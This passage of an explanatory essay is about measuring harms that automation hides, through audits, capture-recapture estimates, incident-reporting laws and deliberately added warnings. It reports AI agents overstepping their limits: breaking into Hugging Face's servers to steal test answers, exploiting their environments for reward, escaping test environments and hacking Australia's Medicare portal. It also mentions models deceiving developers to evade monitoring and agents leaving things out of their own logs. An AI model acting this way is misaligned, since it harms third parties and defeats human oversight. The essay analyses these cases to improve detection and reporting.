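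Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints independently, report both problems and benefits from AI. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service reviewed a small sample of cases and found that up to a third of the responses to its initial assessments seemed to be written or heavily shaped by AI. Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that some submissions cite laws that don't exist. In the most extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. But Harris says this is not yet a major operational problem for the sector.

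AI can also tell people where to complain. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. She attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest contacting her office. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492, or about one extra inquiry for every 16 extra complaints. Many of the new complaints may have been weak or outside her powers, but limited staff could also have kept inquiries down.

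### Who gains a voice

The burdens people notice have always been a biased signal of harm, partly because people who write confidently find it easier to make a formal complaint. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales takes complaints by phone for this reason, and received 236 that way in one year. AI can remove the same barrier for many more people. Carolyn Ellis-Gage, who runs a special school in Norwich where many parents have very low literacy, told Schools Week that AI had been "quite enabling" for them. She said their concerns were no less valid for being hard to put in writing. Harris also says that AI helps people with neurodevelopmental conditions or limited English to explain complicated experiences.

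These are real gains, but whether they correct the overall bias depends on who uses AI. In the earlier example, the well-connected district had 1,000 harmful events and 200 reports, while the poor district had 9,000 events and 90 reports. If AI raises reporting to one in four events in the well-connected district and one in twenty in the poor one, officials receive 250 and 450 reports, and the poor district correctly appears to have the bigger problem. If well-connected residents benefit more, and the rates instead rise to one in two and one in 75, respectively, officials receive 500 and 120 reports. The poor district then reports more than before but looks even better off by comparison.

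The school surveys cannot settle this, because the respondents were staff, not the parents who had written the complaints. AI also helps with only some of the barriers to complaining. It can draft a letter for a tenant who fears her landlord, but she may still be afraid to send it. A parent with two jobs may have time to generate a complaint but not to attend the hearing.

Officials could also undo the gain by taking letters that sound like AI less seriously. This would mainly hurt people who depend on AI, because confident writers could write their own letters. An ombudsman could test for this bias by giving caseworkers the same complaint in two versions, one clearly written by a person and one rewritten by AI, and comparing how often they decide to investigate each.

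## Measuring harm without waiting for complaints

An ombudsman who treats handwritten and AI-written complaints alike still hears only from people who complain. Investigators can supplement those complaints by checking a random sample of decisions, using the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many are on neither, publishing how much work an automatic system is doing, or requiring companies to report incidents.

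### Random audits

A random audit estimates how common a harm is. The auditor first writes down what counts as an error, then draws cases at random from the complete record of decisions, including those nobody contested. Reviewers judge each case without seeing what the system decided. A second reviewer judges some of the same cases to measure how often reviewers disagree.

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10 million decisions a year, and reviewers find 40 errors in a random sample of 1,000. The estimated error rate is 4 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is

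1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The best estimate is therefore 400,000 errors a year, and the true number probably lies between 280,000 and 520,000. The margin would be the same if the agency made 100 million decisions, because it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions behind it. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

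An audit can distinguish between different rates of harm that produce the same number of complaints. In the earlier example, the same 100 reports could come from 2,000 harmful events or from 20,000. If the system makes a million decisions a year, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two harmful decisions in the first case and about 20 in the second.

A sample with no errors does not prove that the system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.3 percent, or 30,000 errors in 10 million decisions. To rule out a rate above one in a million, reviewers would have to check about three million cases without finding an error, so random audits work badly for rare disasters, though they work well for common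 errors.

Auditors can partly get around this by sampling more heavily where errors do the most damage. Suppose 100,000 of the agency's 10 million decisions cut off somebody's benefits altogether. The auditor samples 500 of these and 500 of the rest, and finds 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 10,000 wrongful cutoffs and 198,000 other errors, or 208,000 in total. Without weighting, the 60 errors in 1,000 sampled decisions would give an error rate of 6 percent, or 600,000 errors.

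The agency that runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, audits its payments this way. Every year it draws a random sample of tens of thousands of claims, asks doctors and hospitals for supporting records, and has reviewers decide whether it should have paid. For 2024 it estimated that 7.7 percent of payments in the traditional program, or about $32 billion, were improper. Much of this came from missing or inadequate paperwork, so the figure is a poor measure of how much money went to people who should not have received it.

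### Who judges the sample

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Suppose the agency has an AI model judge the 1,000 cases, and the model, which learned from the same past decisions as the software it is checking, misses 30 of the 40 errors. The audit would then give an error rate of 1 percent, plus or minus 0.6 points, a range that excludes the true rate. A larger sample would narrow that range without correcting the estimate.

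An independent audit needs reviewers who do not work for the system's operator, whose pay does not depend on the result, and who do not rely on the audited model or a closely related one. The reviewers should draw the sample themselves, since an operator that picks the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones. Outside reviewers can also keep working when the operator is short of staff, as Facebook was in 2020 when it failed to produce prevalence figures for two categories of content.

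*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction in testing AI models. Developers can assess their own models, pay contractors to do it, or let third parties in. Bommasani and colleagues prefer third parties because thousands of people are willing to do the work, and these people are more diverse than a company's staff and have no commercial ties to the developer. But AI companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

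California has since passed two laws that could supply qualified reviewers. One sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Registered auditors would still have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

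Even an independent reviewer cannot find an error that leaves no trace in the record. A lender's file on a rejected applicant doesn't show whether she would have repaid the loan. A reviewer can also miss errors by looking at too little at a time. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which AI systems passed tests of single exchanges but became unsafe over a long conversation, or stored misleading material in one session and relied on it in a later one. A reviewer who samples single answers from these systems might approve every one, so reviewers should sample whole conversations, or everything a system did for one user over several months.

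### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases nobody found. Biologists developed it to count fish and other animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For harms, an investigator takes two lists compiled separately through different channels, such as errors customers reported and errors an internal check found, and identifies the cases that appear on both.

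Suppose one channel finds 200 cases, the other finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second channel found 30 of the first channel's 200 cases, or 15 percent. If it also finds 15 percent of all cases, its 150 must be 15 percent of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different cases, which leaves 680 of the estimated 1,000 on neither list. Because only 30 cases appear on both lists, chance alone could put the total between about 700 and 1,300.

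The estimate assumes that the channels are independent, so that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. This is often false because glaring cases are easy for everyone to find, and the method then underestimates the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 100 of them glaring, and each channel finds 80 of the glaring ones. The first channel also finds 120 of the 900 subtle cases and the second finds 70, so the lists still have 200 and 150 entries. But the expected overlap is now about 73, and the estimate drops to about 410.

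The estimate is instead too high when being on one list makes a case less likely to appear on the other. A customer who gets a refund from the company may not complain to a regulator. If this reduces the overlap to 10, the estimate rises to 3,000. An investigator who fails to recognize that two reports describe the same incident will count too few matches, which also raises the estimate.

Independent lists are hard to find, as counts of civilian deaths show. The Pentagon and the monitoring group Airwars each keep a list of harmful strikes, but the Pentagon opens many of its cases because outside groups have reported them. The two lists would therefore overlap too much, and a total estimated from that overlap would be too low.

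With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but the result relies on the model. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission tried this in 2003 for the country's internal conflict of 1980 to 2000. Its lists named about 24,000 people who had died or disappeared, and it estimated the total at about 69,000. The economist Silvio Rendon later reanalyzed the data with different assumptions and estimated about 48,000. Both estimates are far above the number of names, so the method was informative despite the large disagreement.

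If AI absorbs the effects of errors so that customers no longer notice them, customers report none and the method loses one of its lists. The formula becomes 200 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. If customers report 15 cases and three of them match, the estimate is still 1,000, but one more match would lower it to 750 and one fewer would raise it to 1,500.

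A second automated detector is a poor substitute for the customers if it resembles the first. Suppose it finds 150 cases, and 140 of them are among the 200 that the first detector found. The formula gives a total of 214, of which only four are unseen. The company would conclude that it had caught nearly everything, but the high overlap might just mean that both detectors miss the same cases. The estimate also leaves out cases that neither channel could ever find, such as undisclosed demotions on social media.

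### Publishing control effort

An operator can also publish the control effort of its automatic systems next to the results. Useful measures include retries, automatic corrections, overrides (decisions that a person reversed) and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), each counted per thousand tasks. The operator would set a threshold for each count and name somebody who must investigate when the count crosses it. This would put into practice Norman's view that automation should keep people informed as it works.

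Suppose a company sends 100,000 invoices a month. Its software normally corrects 500 before they go out, and customers receive another 100 with mistakes. If the errors occur independently, the monthly number of corrections will typically differ from 500 by about 22, the square root of 500. The company decides to investigate if corrections rise above normal by more than three times that amount, which puts the threshold at about 567. Corrections rise to 540 in February and 600 in March, while customers still receive 100 wrong invoices a month. The company would investigate in March, but a manager who watched only complaints would see no change.

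The company should keep comparing the number of corrections with a fixed starting point. If it raised an alarm only when corrections rose by 10 percent in a month, they could rise by 5 percent every month without triggering the alarm and be 80 percent higher after a year.

OpenAI had warnings of this kind before an incident in 2026, when its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and trying to steal the answers. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in an earlier training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for it. A running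 count of such attempts would have shown the trend. The right warning is easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time OpenAI would have had to separate it from many harmless oddities.

Control effort has several weaknesses as a signal. It rises only if the system detects the problem, which the coding agents in the FeatureArc benchmark mostly failed to do. A rise in overrides can mean that the software has become worse or that staff are checking it more carefully. If managers reward a low override rate, staff can lower it by approving everything. An AI agent that keeps its own log may leave things out. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a separate system authorize an agent's actions, and that each action leave a record of the evidence behind it, how uncertain the agent was, and which rule allowed it.

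### The case for incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling an outside body about harmful events and near misses, either as a duty or voluntarily through an open channel. Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor had asked for advice, call it adverse event reporting, the usual term in medicine. They argue that even perfectly designed safety rules would not prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what happens after companies release their models.

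They expect four benefits from incident reporting. Regulators can discover harms they did not think to look for, because the rules can define an incident by its damage without listing every possible cause. Companies that see a pattern of reports may fix a fault before it causes an expensive accident. Common forms and definitions let government and industry compare what they know. And reporting places a fairly small burden on companies, since they have to act only when an incident occurs.

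The last point is true for companies but less so for governments, which need staff to read and investigate the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting program will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed this. They also recommend starting with a narrow definition of an incident and widening it as evidence comes in, because broad definitions in other fields have sometimes made the important reports hard to find. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to.

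The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs the AI Incidents Monitor, a database that uses machine learning to collect incidents from news stories. It needs no cooperation from companies, but it includes only incidents that journalists have reported. An investigator could compare it with a government's list to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Dramatic incidents would tend to appear on both lists, so the estimate would probably be too low.

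### Aviation's system and the new AI laws

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in aviation can report unsafe events, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received roughly two million reports since 1976. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator but has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover crimes or accidents. Accidents must be reported separately to the National Transportation Safety Board. Norman's account of the fuel leak came from a report to NASA.

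The AI laws mostly work the other way around. They oblige companies to report, and they concentrate on serious harm that has already happened.

| System | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Unsafe events and near misses | NASA | Within 10 days for protection from penalties |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | National authority where the incident occurred | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation |
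| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

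The European row gives the deadlines in the Act as adopted in 2024. High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general start date. However, an amendment passed this year postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Article 73 therefore covers few systems in December 2026. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

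New York's governor and legislators agreed on the 72-hour limit in December 2025, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law that addresses incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

That leaves California's as the main American state law on frontier AI incidents in force today. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and lists the four kinds of incident:

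- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

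The public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. All reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year starting on January 1, 2027, so there is not yet an official count of the reports it has received.

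The Hugging Face breach was an early test of the law, and the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. LawAI, which analyzes AI law, agrees that the first three categories did not apply. It thinks the breach may have met parts of the fourth, but doubts that it met all of them. Yet according to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill was meant to make sure that "severe or high-risk events" are tracked and addressed in time.

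The public learned about the breach anyway, from OpenAI and outside investigators. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A victim that notices an attack can alert others even when the law requires nothing of the attacker.

### The Medicare portal breach

An earlier breach in Australia had no such witness. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government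 body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password.

The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, he said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

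OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

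| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

SB 53 would probably not have shortened any of this. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published account does not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law may have the same gap, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes that law's framework as inspired by California's.

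If the definition had been broad enough, California's 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered the breach. If that was August 12, the report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have made it due 26 days before the email, on August 15. Neither deadline would have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. In the formula for reports, a legal duty raises the share of noticed events that people report, and this event had not yet been noticed.

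A deadline that starts at discovery may give a company a reason not to look. But OpenAI did look, and a duty to report could also push companies to improve their monitoring so that no regulator finds problems before they do. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law also requires them to search their records.

The report would also have gone to the wrong government. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its own agencies, the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The report would also have been confidential. Ziosi and coauthors expect that many governments will want incident reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027 and could name an office to receive such reports, which would be more reliable than an inbox that staff check once a day.

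Random audits would not have helped much either. If one run in a billion ends in a breach like this, even a sample of a million runs would almost certainly miss it. Control effort is more promising. The agent's failed attempt to get data from the health institute was a near miss, and an alert on attempts to reach non-public data might have stopped the agent before it turned to Medicare. At the least, staff could have learned of the breach in June.

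### Incidents that nobody reports

Even a well-designed duty to report will miss incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance with mandatory reporting is low in other areas, such as bad reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works best when the people who report share an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law protects them for coming forward, as it does in aviation. Pilots want to know about dangers in the airspace they share, but an AI company that reports a breach may mainly be giving information to its competitors, prosecutors and customers.

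Some companies seem to want clearer rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18, the state published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent checks throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The governor cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The legislature has not yet enacted the recommendations.

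A wider definition would cover the near misses that SB 53 leaves out, but it would also bring in more reports that turn out not to matter. The state could limit the burden by asking for a few lines about a near miss and a full account only of serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest more documentation for more severe incidents.

A very low count in California's first annual summary could mean that frontier models cause little serious harm, that developers fail to notice the harm, or that the four categories leave most of it out. To test the second possibility, the state could ask a few developers to let outside reviewers search their agents' logs for the same six months. It could then check how many of the incidents the reviewers found were already in the developers' records.

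## Putting a cost or a warning back on purpose

People have to read audits, logs and incident reports to learn from them, just as Knight Capital's staff would have had to read their 97 emails. Other signals, such as the smell of gas in a kitchen, reach people who aren't looking for them. Engineers have deliberately added such signals where none existed naturally or where a machine had removed one. Governments and courts can do something similar by making decision-makers pay for a harm that would otherwise cost them nothing.

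In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Stall warning* requires an airliner to give its pilots a clear warning before it stalls, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to produce enough lift. A visual device that requires the crew's attention "is not acceptable by itself", so many airliners shake the control column in the pilot's hands.

People can miss even a deliberate warning. In 2009, the stall warning on Air France Flight 447 sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, and the airplane crashed into the Atlantic.

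### The smell of gas

Natural gas has almost no smell of its own. In January 1937 the school board in New London, Texas, stopped buying gas from a utility and tapped a pipe of waste gas from a nearby plant to save about $250 a month. According to *When Natural Gas Had No Smell* (Crump, 2024), two bus drivers, a janitor and a welder made the connection. On March 18 a teacher switched on an electric sander, and its spark ignited gas that had leaked into the crawlspace. The explosion killed 270 students and 24 adults.

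Students and teachers had complained of headaches that week, and on the day of the explosion the superintendent and several board members met to look for the cause. Nobody established that gas caused the headaches, and headaches have too many possible causes to be a good warning. The waste gas may have had a faint odor, but the whole town smelled of petroleum.

Within months, Texas authorized its Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, to make rules for adding an odorant to gas, according to the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Natural Gas Odorization*. Many utilities already added one voluntarily, and the federal government required it in 1968.

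*Odorization of gas*, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect the gas at one fifth of the lowest concentration that can explode. For methane, the main component of natural gas, the lowest explosive concentration is about 5 percent of the air, so people should smell the gas at 1 percent. If a steady leak into a closed room brings the gas to 1 percent after 10 minutes, it will reach 5 percent after about 50, which leaves about 40 minutes to get out.

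Gas companies must also test whether people can smell the gas, because a record of how much odorant was injected doesn't prove that they can. In the training slides *Odorization Issues*, Kimbril (2025) advises using a wide variety of testers and treats test results that never vary as a possible problem. He also includes the number of leak calls in an audit. A fall in calls could mean fewer leaks or a weaker smell, so companies need a separate odorant test to tell which.

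Many people don't have the "normal sense of smell" that the rule assumes. In a 1987 test with propane at the required one fifth of the lower explosive limit, 50 of 110 people over 60 could not smell it reliably, nor could 6 of 52 people under 40. NTSB's *Natural Gas Alarms* adds that people may be asleep or in another room, and that soil can strip the odorant from leaking gas. Soil probably stripped the odorant before a fatal house explosion in South Jordan, Utah, in 2024. Gas traveled more than 150 feet underground into the house, and nobody reported a smell, according to KSL's *Odorless natural gas filled home*. The NTSB wants electronic gas alarms in homes, but unlike smoke alarms, they are not generally required.

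In Jackson, Mississippi, the odorant alerted a homeowner to a gas leak but did not prevent a fatal explosion. She smelled gas in November 2023, and a technician from the gas company, Atmos, classed the leak as nonhazardous, so repair could wait a year or more (Insurance Journal (2026)). Her house exploded 68 days later, killing one person. Three days after that, gas from another known leak destroyed two more homes. In *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires*, NTSB blames the company's poor management of leaks. Several other residents had smelled gas but had not reported it, according to NTSB's *Unrepaired Leaks Led to Natural Gas Pipeline Explosions in Mississippi*.

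The person in danger can smell the gas and leave the house, but she needs the company to repair the pipe. The company doesn't smell the gas, so it depends on her call and its own judgment. The NTSB recommended that Atmos check such leaks weekly where soil conditions are bad, and tell people nearby to leave and call every time they smell gas.

### Artificial feel in aircraft

In a small airplane with cables running from the stick to the tail, the pilot feels the air pushing back. As aircraft grew larger and faster in the 1930s and 1940s, that force became too strong for pilots, and designers added hydraulic power. Early systems only assisted the pilot, who still felt part of the load. Fully powered controls removed that feedback, and artificial feel became essential, according to *Stick and Feel System Design* (Gibson and Hess, 1997).

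The natural force on a control surface depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air:

dynamic pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

Some artificial systems, called q-feel, imitate the way control forces rise with airspeed. If moving the stick a certain distance takes 5 pounds of force at 150 knots, it takes 20 pounds at 300 knots in air of the same density. This makes the pilot less likely to make a violent movement at a speed where it could break the airplane. A simple spring is cheaper, but the same movement takes 5 pounds at both speeds.

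Designers did not have to copy the natural forces on the controls exactly. Gibson and Hess quote the engineer Dickinson, who saw an opportunity in "making control forces do what we desire them to do". Regulators have also set minimum forces. For airliners, *Demonstration of static longitudinal stability* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the force on the stick to change by an average of at least 1 pound for every 6 knots of speed. A pilot holding the airplane 60 knots away from its trimmed speed, the speed it keeps with no force on the stick, would have to push or pull with at least about 10 pounds, enough to notice without looking at a gauge.

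Artificial feel has an advantage over the smell of gas because the person who feels the force can correct the problem immediately, but it helps only someone who is holding the controls. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot was turning the wheel, so the captain did not have to push against it.

An office could borrow the idea for software that corrects its own errors. In the earlier invoice example, the company would investigate if automatic corrections rose above 567 in a month. The software could then stop issuing invoices until a manager had examined 20 of the corrected ones, instead of sending her another report. She would feel the delay, but she might also learn to click through the 20 without reading them, so the company would occasionally have to plant errors among them. A forced stop suits invoices much better than, say, an intensive care unit, where the delay could kill someone.

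### War taxes

Remote warfare lowers one burden of war on the public, soldiers' deaths, and borrowing lowers another, the money people pay at the time. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) tested whether people would support a war less if they had to pay for it as it was fought. They described hypothetical wars to more than 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, varying the kind of conflict and whether the government paid by borrowing or with a tax.

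The tax lowered support by 11 percent on average and by up to 16 percent, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*. Support fell in both countries, across parties and for every type of conflict. In one case, where respondents might have put security ahead of money, it fell from a narrow majority of 51.7 percent to 43.6 percent, according to Daily Kos' *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it*. That is a fall of 8.1 percentage points, or 16 percent of the original support, and the two measures are easy to confuse in accounts of the research. In a follow-up with American respondents, taxes reduced support by 12 percent, and casualties reduced it by 20 percent.

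These experiments may have the weakness that McDonald and Walsh found in early studies of drones. Someone who reads that a war needs its own tax may imagine a longer or more expensive war than someone who reads about borrowing. Respondents also learned about the tax from the survey, but people might notice a real war tax withheld from their wages as little as drivers notice an electronic toll.

Leaders seem to fear the reaction. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Kreps said that President Johnson delayed a tax for Vietnam because he expected it to reduce support for the war and draw scrutiny to his social programs. Congress passed the tax in 1968, three years after he sent ground troops, and it was the last American war tax. On the same program, Matt DiGiuseppe said he found that countries spend more on their militaries when they can borrow more easily, and less when credit tightens.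 His finding is based on actual budgets rather than opinions, but credit and military spending could both rise for other reasons.

Taxpayers feel a war tax, and they can vote the government out. But the tax depends on what a war costs, not how much harm it does. A remote campaign costing $1 billion, spread over 150 million taxpayers, would come to less than $7 each however many foreign civilians it killed. A war tax would therefore restrain an invasion far more than a drone campaign. Kreps wants some system of accountability to take the place of taxes and casualties, and does not call for more of either.

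### Liability, insurance and compensation

Legal liability puts the cost on a company that can often change the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discounted fare. He learned of the mistake when the airline refused his refund, and he had kept a screenshot.

Most people harmed by an automated decision have less information to base a claim on. Suppose an AI system causes 10,000 losses of $1,000 a year, and the company could prevent them for $2 million. If everyone claimed, the company would owe $10 million and would fix the fault. If only 5 percent claim, it owes $500,000 and saves money by leaving the fault alone. A court could correct for this by making the company pay 20 times the loss in each successful claim, which would bring the total back to $10 million, but courts usually reserve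 damages on that scale for serious misconduct. So when people stop noticing harm, they complain less, and liability gives companies less reason to prevent it.

European law is about to make claims easier. EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but someone who wrongly loses a job or a loan has to use other laws. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. American courts mostly apply existing state law on negligence and defective products.

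Insurance could signal risk before anyone is hurt. If an insurer charges more to cover a risky system, the buyer sees a price for the risk, much as investors would have seen one in Grossman's put options. But insurers need records of past losses to set that price, and AI has a short history. In January 2026, American insurers gained standard wording, drafted by the data company Verisk, for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London sell specialized AI cover.

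If an insurance policy excludes AI failures, the business bears their whole cost. That should get its attention, but victims may receive nothing if it can't pay. Full insurance gives the business less reason to prevent failures (moral hazard), unless the premium rises after losses or depends on safety tests. The higher premium may also fall on the wrong company. A hospital that pays more because of its AI scribe can change suppliers or check the notes more carefully, but only the developer can retrain the model.

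Companies could also pay people without waiting for a claim. Since 2019 the largest British broadband providers have automatically compensated customers for slow repairs and missed appointments, although a customer usually still has to report the fault. A benefits agency could go further and pay everyone affected by an error found in an audit. The agency would then feel the cost of errors that nobody reported, and the victims would be better off.

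A payment for harm has to be large enough for the payer to notice. In December 2019 Congress authorized the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments for civilians its forces had harmed, roughly 0.0004 percent of its budget. A family might value the money and the acknowledgment, but $3 million a year will not make a commander plan differently. A payment can also hide the harm if the recipient has to promise silence, so the payer should publish the number of payments and the reasons for them.

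### What a one percent human share would catch

An organization could keep people in the work by giving them a random 1 percent of cases. For a benefits agency that makes 10 million decisions a year, that is 100,000 cases. If caseworkers recognize a fault in half the affected cases they handle, the results depend heavily on how common the fault is:

| Fault affects | Affected cases a year | In the human share | Recognized | Chance of recognizing at least one in a year |
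|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decision in 25 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |

Caseworkers would see the common fault on the first day but would recognize the rarest one only about once in 20 years. Raising the human share to 10 percent would cost ten times as much and increase the yearly chance of catching the rarest fault to only 40 percent.

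At half an hour a case, the 1 percent share takes 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time employees. A random audit of 1,000 cases takes 500 hours and gives a good estimate of a common error, so the agency shouldn't keep caseworkers just to measure error rates. But a caseworker who talks to applicants may learn things that an audit of records can't show, such as that a form confuses them or that some people have given up applying. Handling cases also preserves the kind of skill that the dosimetrists in the radiotherapy study felt they were losing.

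Caseworkers, like auditors, should decide without seeing the software's answer. The software's decision could take effect at once, so that applicants whose cases also go to a caseworker don't wait weeks longer than everyone else. The agency would then compare the two decisions and correct any mistake.

Rotating the work spreads skill and tedium across the staff but makes patterns harder to see. If 500 employees take turns, each handles 200 cases a year, and the five recognized cases of a 1-in-10,000 fault will probably go to five different people. Each may dismiss the one she saw as a fluke unless they share a log. They also need the authority to make somebody change the software.

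### Protecting staff who report AI risks

When employees already see a problem, protecting them may help more than adding another detector. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares if they criticized the company. It dropped these terms after the press reported them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

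The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team or a contractor would need a different law for protection. Someone who reported a harm too small to count as a catastrophic risk, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, might too. California's general whistleblower law would cover some of these people if they reasonably believed the company had broken the law.

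European protection covers more people. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, before that protection began. In the United States, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect contractors.

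Suppose 50 people witness a harm and legal protection raises each one's chance of reporting it from 0.5 to 2 percent. The chance of at least one report then rises from 22 to 64 percent. Nobody has measured how much these laws change that chance. They also do nothing for a harm that no employee has noticed.

### Suffering as a source of information

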